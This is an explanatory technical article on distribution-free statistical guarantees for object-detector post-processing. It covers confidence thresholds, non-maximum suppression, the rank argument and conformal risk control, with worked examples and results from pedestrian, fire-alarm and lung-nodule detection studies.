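# Distribution-free statistical guarantees for object-detection post-processing

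## How does an object detector produce its final boxes, and what can a guarantee promise?

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a rectangular box around each one and naming it. Engineers use detectors to find pedestrians in front of cars, signals beside railway lines and suspected tumours in medical scans. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks whose raw output is a long list of candidate boxes, most of them redundant or wrong. A few simple rules, called post-processing, reduce this list to the boxes that the rest of the system acts on.

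Engineers can change a detector's post-processing settings without retraining the network, which makes post-processing a convenient place to control errors. They keep the trained network fixed and use labelled images that were not used in training to choose settings that keep the error rate on new images below a stated limit. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can do this without any model of how the images are distributed.

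### From candidate boxes to a final list

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector as a function that takes an image and returns a large, fixed number of candidates. Each candidate consists of a box (the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners), a list of class probabilities that add up to one, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Networks differ in how they compute the score, but the description fits most of the common families, including YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR.

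Two rules then shorten the list. The confidence threshold discards every candidate whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates, since a network usually proposes several boxes round the same object. NMS identifies duplicates by their overlap. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. For example, if two squares of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67.

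The usual form of NMS is greedy. OpenMV's *Non-max suppression*, a page of documentation for small programmable cameras, gives the steps:

1. Sort the candidate boxes by score.
2. Keep the box with the highest score.
3. Remove every other box whose IoU with the kept box reaches a chosen suppression threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 with the boxes that remain, until none are left.

(OpenMV's own code runs a softer variant, which lowers the score of an overlapping box by an amount that depends on the overlap and drops the box only if the new score is too low.)

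This invented example applies the greedy version to five boxes in an image of three pedestrians, one partly hidden behind another. Every box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and all have the same vertical position, so two boxes shifted horizontally by *d* pixels have an IoU of (40 − *d*)/(40 + *d*).

| Box | Left edge (pixels) | Score | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | the front pedestrian |
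| B | 105 | 0.80 | the front pedestrian again |
| C | 112 | 0.60 | the pedestrian behind |
| D | 300 | 0.70 | a third pedestrian, further off |
| E | 308 | 0.30 | the third pedestrian again |

With a suppression threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps A, then removes B (IoU 0.78) and C (IoU 0.54). D has the highest remaining score, so NMS keeps it and removes E (IoU 0.67). The final list is A and D, and the pedestrian behind has no box even though the network proposed a good one. With a suppression threshold of 0.7, NMS still removes B but keeps C and E, so all three pedestrians have a box and the third has two.

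A confidence threshold of 0.5 would remove the surplus box E and leave a perfect answer. A threshold of 0.65 would also remove C. Applying the threshold before or after greedy NMS gives the same result, because a box can suppress only lower-scoring boxes, so those below the threshold never affect those above it.

Many users leave both settings at their defaults. Ultralytics' *Configuration*, the settings page for the widely used YOLO detectors, lists default prediction thresholds of 0.25 for confidence and 0.5 for suppression. By default, suppression applies only between boxes of the same class, and the software returns at most 300 boxes per image. Some recent versions also offer an output stage that needs no NMS. Ultralytics returns each remaining box as four corner coordinates, a confidence and a class.

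Andéol and colleagues also add a margin around each box and replace its single class label with a set of plausible labels. They treat NMS as part of the frozen detector. It is harder to say whether a guarantee can also cover the suppression threshold.

### Counting the errors

Matching pairs predicted boxes with annotated objects so that errors can be counted. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (Asad, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, which goes through the predicted boxes from highest score to lowest and compares each with the unpaired annotated object it overlaps most. If the IoU is at least 0.5, the two are paired and the prediction counts as a true positive. Otherwise it is a false positive, or false alarm. An annotated object left unpaired at the end is a false negative, or miss. Because each object can be paired only once,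 a second box on the same apple is a false alarm.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of annotated objects that have a partner:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The miss fraction of an image is one minus its recall. In the pedestrian example, suppose the annotated boxes have left edges at 101, 114 and 301. The list A and D then has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and a miss fraction of 1/3. The longer list A, C, D and E has a miss fraction of 0, but it contains one false alarm, so its precision is 3/4. An image has no definite number of true negatives, the places where the detector rightly found nothing, so people usually report false alarms per image instead of as a percentage.

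These counts depend on debatable conventions. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, point out that a second box on a real pedestrian disturbs an automated car much less than a "ghost" box on an empty stretch of road, though the standard count treats the two alike. They also argue that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the vehicle. Any guarantee about misses or false alarms depends on these conventions too, because it limits the errors as the matching rule counts them.

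### Average precision and the threshold in use

Published comparisons of detectors mostly rank them by average precision (AP). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by computing precision and recall at a series of confidence thresholds (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020, *One Metric to Measure them All*). The mean AP over all object classes is often written mAP.

AP is therefore a summary over many thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses only one. Oksuz and colleagues construct three sets of detections for one image, all with the same AP. In one set, half the boxes are false alarms but no object is missed. In another, there are no false alarms but half the objects are missed. In the third, the boxes fit their objects poorly. AP also doesn't help in choosing a threshold. Discarding low-scoring boxes can only shrink the area under the curve, so choosing a threshold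 by AP alone would mean keeping every box.

The apple study contains a real example of this. Asad and colleagues trained six detectors on orchard photographs and compared them on 183 validation images containing 1,511 apples. Two of the detectors, RT-DETR-L and YOLOv10n, had almost equal mAP at a matching IoU of 0.5 (0.9506 and 0.9501). But at a confidence threshold of 0.05, RT-DETR-L produced 5,061 false alarms and YOLOv10n produced 745, or about 28 and 4 per image. RT-DETR-L also found 21 more apples. The comparison shows that detectors with almost equal mAP can produce very different numbers of false alarms at the same threshold. It does not show that RT-DETR-L is the worse detector, because 0.05 is a very low threshold and a higher one would surely remove many of the false alarms.

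With Ultralytics' default settings, the published mAP and the running system's boxes come from the same network with different post-processing. The software computes mAP with a confidence threshold of 0.001 and a suppression threshold of 0.7, but its prediction mode uses 0.25 and 0.5. The summary precision and recall reported with the mAP are measured at another confidence threshold, the one with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on the validation data.

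### Why a default threshold is not enough

Missed objects matter much more in driving, rail and radiology than in photo sorting, because the later stages of the system cannot react to a pedestrian, signal or tumour that the detector missed. False alarms also cause problems, such as unnecessary braking, but they at least leave a detection that can be checked. An engineer who has to justify such a system needs to know what fraction of objects it will miss at its operating threshold, and a default of 0.25 or 0.5 does not provide that information.

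Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured how much two detectors can differ at the same default threshold. The study ran two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a collection of pictures with and without fire or smoke. An image raised an alarm if any box in it reached the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. At 0.25, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. Confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% chance that an object is present, and its meaning can differ between networks.

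Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. For each detector, they looked for the highest confidence threshold at which it missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h. This threshold varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so each detector needed its own. Seven of the 44 still missed a pedestrian within that distance at a threshold of 0.01.

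Tuning the threshold on labelled images until the error rate looks acceptable doesn't guarantee the same rate on new images. The measured rate is only an estimate, and it may be too low by chance, particularly when the labelled set is small. Conformal prediction accounts for this uncertainty when setting the threshold.

### The rank argument

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into a part for training and a part for calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents it as a recipe for any trained model. The recipe starts with a score that is large when the model's output fits the truth badly, such as one minus the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. Computing this score for each of *n* calibration examples gives $s_1, \dots,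 s_n$. The score $s_{n+1}$ of a new example is unknown because its true label is unknown, so the aim is to find a number that $s_{n+1}$ will probably not exceed.

The assumption that makes this possible is exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, identify exchangeability as the property the method depends on. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, and the same fixed score function is applied to all of them, then their scores are exchangeable too.

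Now line up all *n* + 1 scores from smallest to largest. The new one has no special status among them, so, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts the argument, its rank is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, *n* + 1 (leaving ties aside). The chance that its rank is at most *k* is therefore $k/(n+1)$. Choose

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where α is the error rate one is prepared to accept and the brackets mean rounding up, and let $\hat q$ be the *k*-th smallest calibration score. If the new score ranks among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and so it cannot be larger than $\hat q$. Hence

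$$P(s_{n+1} \le \hat q) \;\ge\; \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only raise this probability. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) traces non-parametric rank tests, an older branch of statistics, to the same property of ranks.

The "+1" makes the result exact. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula picks the 451st smallest score, and 451/501 is 0.9002. Without the "+1", it would pick the 450th, since 450 is 90% of 500, but 450/501 is 0.898, just short of the target. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) derives the same correction by setting the unseen score to infinity, the worst case.

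The formula also gives a minimum size for the calibration set, which is 19 examples for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer examples, *k* exceeds *n* and $\hat q$ must be infinite for the guarantee to hold, which makes the guarantee useless.

For a classifier, the last step is to report every label whose score is at most $\hat q$. Suppose a detector gives the object in a box probabilities of 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.08 for signpost, and $\hat q$ is 0.75. The set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so it is {pedestrian, cyclist}. The probability that such a set contains the true label is called its coverage, and it is at least 1 − α by the rank argument.

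Sandireddy applied the same reasoning directly to a detector's threshold. The score of an image was the confidence of its best box. Low scores are the bad ones here, so the threshold is the $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$-th lowest score among *n* calibration images that contain fire or smoke. With 999 such images and α = 0.05, it would be the 50th lowest score, and a new image with fire or smoke would fall below it with probability at most 50/1000. In the experiment, the 5% limit led to typical thresholds of 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. Over 200 random splits of the test images into calibration and evaluation halves, the two detectors missed 4.8% and 4.9% on average. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so the experiment checks the method only when its assumption holds, and does not show whether images from next year's cameras will satisfy that assumption.

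In the pedestrian study, most of the detectors had some threshold that missed none of the 348 foreground pedestrians. If the lowest-scoring of the 348 sets the threshold, a 349th pedestrian can still score lower. By the rank argument, the chance of that is at most 1/349, about 0.3%, if the pedestrians are exchangeable. This bound only illustrates the arithmetic, because pedestrians in the same photograph share its lighting and crowd, and Feifel and colleagues had already used the same images to choose which version of each network to keep.

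### What the guarantee covers

"Distribution-free" means that the result holds for any distribution of images and any quality of detector. The result still assumes exchangeability, so the calibration images have to resemble the images met in deployment. They need not resemble the training images, and Andéol and colleagues note that one may take a network trained elsewhere and calibrate it for a new task. Successive video frames or a change of weather can break exchangeability.

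"Finite-sample" means that the inequality holds exactly for the number of calibration examples at hand. Many statistical results are only approximations that improve as the data grow, but the rank argument uses no approximation, so it is as valid with 100 examples as with 100,000.

Neither property makes the output useful. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate, but only because they are large random collections of labels. A guarantee does not improve a bad detector, whose weakness shows up as very large label sets or many false alarms.

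The main limit on the guarantee is that it is marginal, which means that the probability is an average over all new examples and over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. In Sandireddy's experiment, the detection rate varied by about one percentage point between random divisions, so a particular calibrated detector can slightly exceed its miss limit. The average over examples hides larger differences. With the miss limit at 5%, the two detectors caught more than 99% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those that showed smoke alone. The easy images offset the hard ones in the average, which matters because faint smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire.

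The rank argument applies directly to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an alarm sounds. But a detector can be partly right, as when it misses two of the ten pedestrians in a street image. Limiting the expected fraction of missed pedestrians calls for an extension named conformal risk control.

Every version of the guarantee limits an error rate and doesn't apply to any single image. If a fire detector has a miss limit of 5%, we should expect up to fifty misses among a thousand future images with fire or smoke, but the method can't identify which images those will be. Lowering the threshold may not produce a box in some of those images. Sandireddy found that YOLOv8n proposed no boxes in the four images with fire or smoke that it scored lowest, even at a confidence of 0.001. An image-level alarm can still meet a very strict limit in such a case if its threshold drops to zero, which makes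 it sound for every image.

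## How can the confidence threshold be set to limit missed objects?

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces missed objects but increases false alarms. To limit misses with the fewest false alarms, an engineer therefore wants the highest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. Conformal risk control (CRC), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2024), finds such a threshold even when the loss on an image is a fraction between 0 and 1.

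### The rule

Conformal risk control (CRC) sets a single parameter, λ, with larger values being more cautious. For a confidence threshold *t*, we can take λ = 1 − *t*, so lowering the threshold increases caution. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on image *i* at that setting, such as the fraction of its objects that are missed.

The loss must have a known upper limit *B*, which is 1 for a miss fraction. It must also be monotone, never rising as λ grows. Confidence thresholds suit this requirement because their outputs are nested, so every box kept at a threshold of 0.5 is also kept at 0.3. If matching goes from the highest-scoring box to the lowest, the extra boxes cannot undo earlier pairs, and an object found at 0.5 is still found at 0.3. A matching rule that recomputes all pairs when a box is added may lack this property. Finally, the loss at the most cautious setting must be at most α on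 every image, which is harder for a detector to meet.

With $\hat R(\lambda)$ for the mean loss over *n* calibration images, CRC picks the least cautious setting that passes a slightly tightened test:

$$\hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image is then at most α:

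$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha.$$

Suppose an engineer has 499 calibration images and wants an expected miss fraction of at most 0.1. The table lists invented mean miss fractions at five thresholds, each with its corrected value, (499 × mean + 1)/500.

| Confidence threshold | Mean miss fraction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.2116 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.1417 |
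| 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.1028 |
| 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.0988 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.0818 |

The rule picks 0.15, the highest threshold with a corrected value of at most 0.1. The correction is small but can change the choice. For example, a threshold with a mean miss fraction of 0.099 would meet the limit before correction but not after, because its corrected value is 0.1008. In practice, the search would also try thresholds between those in the table. Because the mean loss never decreases as the threshold rises, a binary search finds the answer quickly.

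When the loss can only be 0 or 1, CRC gives the same threshold as the rank argument. For the fire alarm with 999 calibration images and a limit of 5%, the test allows up to 49 missed images, because (49 + 1)/1000 = 0.05. The threshold is therefore the 50th lowest score.

### Why the rule works

The proof compares CRC with a hypothetical rule that also uses the new image's labels. This rule picks λ′, the least cautious setting at which the mean loss over all *n* + 1 images is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′ in practice, but it does not depend on the order of the images. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is the mean of the *n* + 1 losses, which is at most α.

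CRC replaces the unknown loss of the new image with the worst possible value, *B*. This can only raise the mean:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1}.$$

Any setting that passes the CRC test also passes the imaginary test, so $\hat\lambda$ is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. The loss never increases as the setting becomes more cautious, so $L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda) \le L_{n+1}(\lambda')$. Taking expectations of both sides gives the guarantee.

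In the worked example, the two rules give the same result. At a threshold of 0.2, the 499 miss fractions add up to about 50.4, so the mean over 500 images exceeds 0.1 even if the detector misses nothing in the new image. At 0.15, they add up to about 48.4, so the mean stays below 0.1 even if the detector misses every object in the new image.

The term *B*/(*n* + 1) is needed because one of the *n* + 1 losses is unknown. As in the rank argument, the size of the calibration set limits how small α can be. With *B* = 1, the corrected value is 1/(*n* + 1) even if the detector misses nothing in the calibration images. For 499 images this is 0.002, so no threshold can meet the condition for a smaller α.

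The guarantee is only slightly conservative for less strict limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is also at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1) if the losses are independent, are never negative and have zero probability of jumping at any fixed setting. Under these conditions, searching all thresholds with 499 images and α = 0.1 would give an expected miss fraction between 0.096 and 0.1.

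Their experiments agree with this. In the first, a network marked the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. In the second, a network listed the kinds of object in everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and the loss was the fraction of kinds it left out. With 4,000 calibration images, the mean loss was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Because the loss varies between splits, a high-probability guarantee is needed to limit the chance that a single calibrated system's average loss exceeds α.

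Monotonicity is essential to the proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that sometimes rises with caution, and for which the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever the limit. They repair such losses by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The repaired loss is monotone, but if the original rises steeply anywhere, the rule has to choose a very cautious setting. CRC therefore suits misses much better than false alarms, which become more frequent as the threshold falls.

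### Three ways to count misses

The theorem holds for any loss that meets its conditions, so the meaning of the guarantee depends on the loss the engineer chooses. For the confidence threshold, Andéol and colleagues define two losses that only count boxes. *Box-count-threshold* is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than the image has annotated objects, and 0 otherwise. *Box-count-recall* is the shortfall as a fraction of the number of objects, so 8 boxes for 10 objects give a loss of 0.2. Neither loss penalises surplus boxes, because doing so would break monotonicity.

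The third option is the miss fraction, which requires each object to have a matching box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used it to calibrate a YOLOv8x detector for road scenes. A box matched an object if their IoU was at least 0.5 and the box had the right group of classes (vehicle, two-wheeler or person). The exact class did not have to match, on the grounds that mistaking a car for a truck is not a safety miss.

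The earlier example of three pedestrians shows how the losses differ. Box A (score 0.90) fits the pedestrian in front, box C (0.60) fits the one behind, and box D (0.70) fits the third. Suppose the detector also proposes box F (0.75) around a lamp post.

| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Box-count-threshold | Box-count-recall | Miss fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
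| 0.72 | A, F | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.65 | A, F, D | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | A, F, D, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the detector keeps three boxes for three pedestrians, so both count losses are zero. But one box surrounds a lamp post, and the pedestrian behind has none. The count losses ignore location, so a false alarm can offset a missed object. A poor detector that scatters boxes over every image could easily keep these losses low.

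With one-to-one matching, the number of matched objects can't exceed the number of boxes, so the miss fraction is always at least as large as box-count-recall. A limit on the miss fraction therefore also limits box-count-recall, but not vice versa.

Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that their count losses do not account for location. They use these losses in the first step of SeqCRC, a procedure whose later steps add margins to the boxes and produce sets of class labels. If a system stops after choosing a threshold, a count guarantee gives very little assurance that the detector found the objects.

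Box-count-threshold is much stricter than box-count-recall, the other count loss, because it penalizes being one box short as heavily as having no boxes at all. Using the DETR detector, 2,500 calibration images from COCO and a limit of 0.02, Andéol and colleagues had to keep 26.4 boxes per image with box-count-threshold and 18.9 with box-count-recall. Taylor and colleagues reran the same code with YOLOv8x and kept 18.0 and 11.5, respectively.

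### Averaging over images or over objects

CRC as described so far averages the miss fraction over images, so an image with one object counts as much as an image with fifty. The common alternative is to pool the objects from all images and compute the fraction that the detector missed.

The two averages can differ considerably. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two lung scans. A detector finds 9 of the 10 nodules (small growths that may be early cancers) in one scan and 1 of the 2 in the other. It finds 10 of the 12 nodules overall, or 83%, but its average over the two scans is (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%.

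Hulsman and colleagues argue for averaging over scans, because pooling gives little weight to patients with few nodules. If the difficult nodules belong to a small group of patients, a system can have a good pooled score and still serve that group badly. A radiologist might reasonably prefer the pooled figure as a measure of usefulness, but each patient cares about the result on their own scan.

The choice is less clear for street scenes. Averaging over images gives a loss of 1 for missing a lone pedestrian and 0.05 for missing one pedestrian in a crowd of twenty. The limit therefore allows many more missed people on crowded streets than on nearly empty roads. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the system uses its detections, and the engineer has to decide this before calibrating.

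The statistical assumptions are another reason to use images as the unit. Andéol and colleagues point out that an object-level guarantee implicitly assumes that objects in the same image are independent, while an image-level guarantee does not.

CRC can limit the pooled share while still treating the image as the unit. Let $m_i(\lambda)$ be the number of objects missed in image *i* and $k_i$ the number annotated. Take the loss to be $m_i(\lambda) - \alpha k_i$ and set its limit to zero. The theorem allows negative losses, and this one never exceeds (1 − α)*K* if no image has more than *K* objects. The test becomes

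$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(\lambda) + (1-\alpha)K \;\le\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i,$$

and the result is $\mathbb{E}[m_{n+1}] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[k_{n+1}]$, so the expected number of misses is at most α times the expected number of objects. For 499 images with 2,000 objects in total, at most 20 in any image, and α = 0.1, the calibration images may contain up to 200 − 18 = 182 misses, or 9.1%. The allowance for the unseen image is larger than before because one crowded image can add many misses at once.

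Some published object-level guarantees do not cover missed objects. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, explains that a guarantee for individual boxes needs a rule for matching predictions to objects, and that the IoU required for a match strongly affects which predictions the guarantee covers. Such a calculation leaves out any object without a matching prediction. The guarantee therefore describes how well the boxes fit the objects the detector found, and it can hold even when the detector misses half of all objects present.

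Andéol and colleagues give images without objects a loss of zero. This is natural, since there is nothing to miss, but it lowers the average loss. If half the images are empty, a limit of 0.1 on the overall average allows an average miss fraction of 0.2 in the images that contain objects. Calibrating only on images with objects avoids this, and the guarantee then applies to new images with objects. Sandireddy did this for the fire alarm, and Hulsman and colleagues did it for the lung scans.

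### Objects the detector never proposes

Lowering the confidence threshold can only recover an object if a suitable candidate box exists. The network may have proposed no box for the object, or only one too inaccurate to match it. NMS may also have removed the right box, as it did for the pedestrian behind when the suppression threshold was 0.5. That pedestrian is missed at every confidence threshold, so the image's miss fraction cannot fall below 1/3.

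No threshold can bring the miss fraction below the average of these unavoidable losses. Taylor and colleagues measured this minimum for YOLOv8x on road images, many of them in bad weather. Even when they kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, up to 300 per image, 11–18% of the objects had no match. With a miss-fraction limit of 0.05, no threshold for this detector would pass the test, however many calibration images were available. Calibration did work with a limit of 0.2. On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, thresholds set separately for each kind of weather gave miss fractions of 0.188–0.194 on held-out images.

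The floor depends partly on the matching rule. Lowering the required IoU allows some unmatched objects to count as matched, which lowers the floor but weakens the claim about location. Raising the suppression threshold may also lower the floor, because NMS then removes fewer good boxes, but it leaves more duplicates.

A floor below α also affects the proof, because the theorem requires the loss at the most cautious setting to be at most α on every image. If the detector proposes no box for the only pedestrian in an image, the loss there is 1 at every threshold, and the condition fails. Andéol and colleagues therefore add this condition as an assumption in their guarantee for the confidence step.

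The damage is often small. The proof breaks only for draws of images in which the mean loss over all *n* + 1 exceeds α even at the most cautious setting. Following the same steps, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \bar L(\lambda_{\max}) - \alpha\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar L(\lambda_{\max})$ is that mean. Take a floor of 0.05, a limit of 0.1 and 499 calibration images, all drawn independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then keeps the extra term below 0.001. With a floor close to the limit or only a few dozen images, it can be much larger.

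An exact repair is to add one more setting, beyond the lowest threshold, at which the system does not rely on the detector. It might hand every image to a person or stop the vehicle, and a fire alarm could sound on every image. If we define the loss of this fallback as zero, the condition holds for every image and the theorem applies in full. The rule selects the fallback only when no threshold passes the test.

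The repair makes the guarantee valid but does not improve the detector. With a loss floor of 0.11 and a limit of 0.05, every image would go to a person. A graded fallback would be more useful. Once the threshold reached its minimum, the procedure could increase caution further by sending a growing share of images to a person, starting with those that a fixed score marks as difficult. Losses would still only fall as caution rises, so CRC could choose the share. If the score were no better than chance, a person would have to take about 55% of the images, since leaving 45% to the detector gives a loss of 0.45 × 0.11, or about 0.05. If the score picked out the images with missing boxes, the share would be far smaller.

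The zero is also assumed by definition, not measured. People also miss objects. If the person who takes over might overlook a pedestrian, the guarantee covers only the automatic part of the system, and human error needs separate evidence.

### A full example: lung nodules

The lung-nodule study applied CRC to a detector's confidence threshold, with a miss fraction as the loss. It used LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Four experienced radiologists marked each scan, first independently and then after seeing one another's anonymous marks, but they did not have to agree. All four marked only 928 of the 2,669 lesions that at least one of them marked as nodules of 3 mm or more. A radiologist who takes over a scan as the fallback therefore wouldn't have zero loss when measured against every colleague's marks.

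Hulsman and colleagues used an existing detector that its developers had trained on 601 of these scans, counting only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. From the remaining scans they built four overlapping sets for calibration and testing. In one set they counted every nodule that any radiologist had marked, and in the others they counted only nodules marked by at least two, three or four radiologists.

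The detector covers each scan with a dense grid of three-dimensional boxes and keeps up to 100,000 of them before NMS. Under the lenient matching rule, a nodule counted as found if any kept box overlapped it at all. Hulsman and colleagues chose this rule partly to avoid a floor on the miss rate, and only two nodules had no matching box, both because of errors in the recorded coordinates. Because any overlap counts, the guarantee covers only a nodule's rough location, which they argue is mainly what a radiologist needs.

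They set the limit on the miss fraction to 0.1, so the target sensitivity (the share of nodules found, averaged over scans) was 90%. They randomly split each set into equal calibration and test halves 10,000 times. For comparison, they ran the detector at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table gives average results, with false positives per scan.

| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Scans | Nodules | Sensitivity at 0.5 | False positives at 0.5 | Sensitivity with CRC | False positives with CRC |
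|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 277 | 629 | 71.29% | 1.66 | 90.74% | 118.35 |
| At least 2 | 197 | 381 | 83.35% | 2.06 | 90.65% | 14.24 |
| At least 3 | 98 | 197 | 90.34% | 1.70 | 91.35% | 2.25 |
| All 4 | 83 | 130 | 90.60% | 2.04 | 91.43% | 2.75 |

CRC met the target on all four sets. Where at least three radiologists agreed, it reached a sensitivity of 91.35% with 2.25 false positives per scan. Such systems usually run at one to four false positives per scan in clinics. According to Hulsman and colleagues, this sensitivity is higher than individual radiologists generally achieve, but with slightly more false positives.

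The extra 1.35 points above the target come at least partly from the small calibration set. With 49 scans, the correction requires a mean miss fraction of at most 4/49, or 8.2%, in the calibration half. The fixed threshold also happened to exceed 90% on this set, so here CRC mainly added a guarantee to a system that already performed well.

On the set that included every radiologist's marks, by contrast, the fixed threshold found only 71% of the nodules. CRC restored the sensitivity to about 91%, but with 118 false positives per scan, a result that Hulsman and colleagues consider of no practical benefit to radiologists. The detector was trained on nodules that at least three experts agreed on, and it gave many of the disputed ones very low scores. To find enough of them, CRC had to set the threshold so low that many false positives passed it too.

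At such low thresholds, a small increase in sensitivity adds many false positives. The 2024 version of the study also tested ordinary tuning, which picks the threshold that finds 90% of the pooled calibration nodules and makes no correction. On the set with every radiologist's marks, Hulsman and colleagues obtained a sensitivity of 89.7% with 46.6 false positives per scan using ordinary tuning. CRC's sensitivity was one percentage point higher, but it produced another 72 false positives per scan. Where at least three radiologists agreed, the two methods gave nearly the same results, with 2.39 false positives per scan for ordinary tuning and 2.25 for CRC.

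Every scan in the study contained at least one nodule that counted. Many scans in a screening programme contain none, and the study did not measure how many false positives the calibrated detector would produce on such scans.

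## Can the guarantee hold for the one detector that is deployed?

CRC limits the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration set and the new image. But an engineer calibrates once and may then use the resulting threshold for years. If the calibration images were unusually easy, the threshold will be too high, and the detector's expected loss will exceed the limit for as long as that threshold is in use. Andéol and colleagues warn that the CRC inequality need not hold for every calibration set.

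Let $R(\lambda)$ be the risk of a fixed setting $\lambda$, meaning its average loss over all the images the system might process. Once calibration has produced $\hat\lambda$, the deployed detector's risk $R(\hat\lambda)$ is fixed but not known exactly. A different calibration set could have given a different risk. CRC guarantees that the average of these risks over possible calibration sets is at most $\alpha$, so an individual detector's risk can exceed $\alpha$.

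### How far a single calibration can stray

For yes-or-no losses there is an exact formula for the spread. Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, we can treat them as uniform numbers between 0 and 1. On that scale, the coverage of the calibrated system equals its threshold, which is the *k*-th smallest of *n* uniform numbers. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

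$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

If scores can tie, the coverage tends to be at least as high as this formula predicts.

With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with mean 0.900 and standard deviation 0.0095. It therefore typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, the range that Angelopoulos and Bates give. About 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.9. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, from about 0.030 for 100 calibration examples to 0.003 for 10,000.

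In the fire-alarm example, the threshold was the 50th lowest of 999 scores, so the true miss rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. The rate exceeds the 5% limit in about 48% of calibrations but exceeds 6.5% in only about 2%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, and the tail determines how often a bad calibration occurs.

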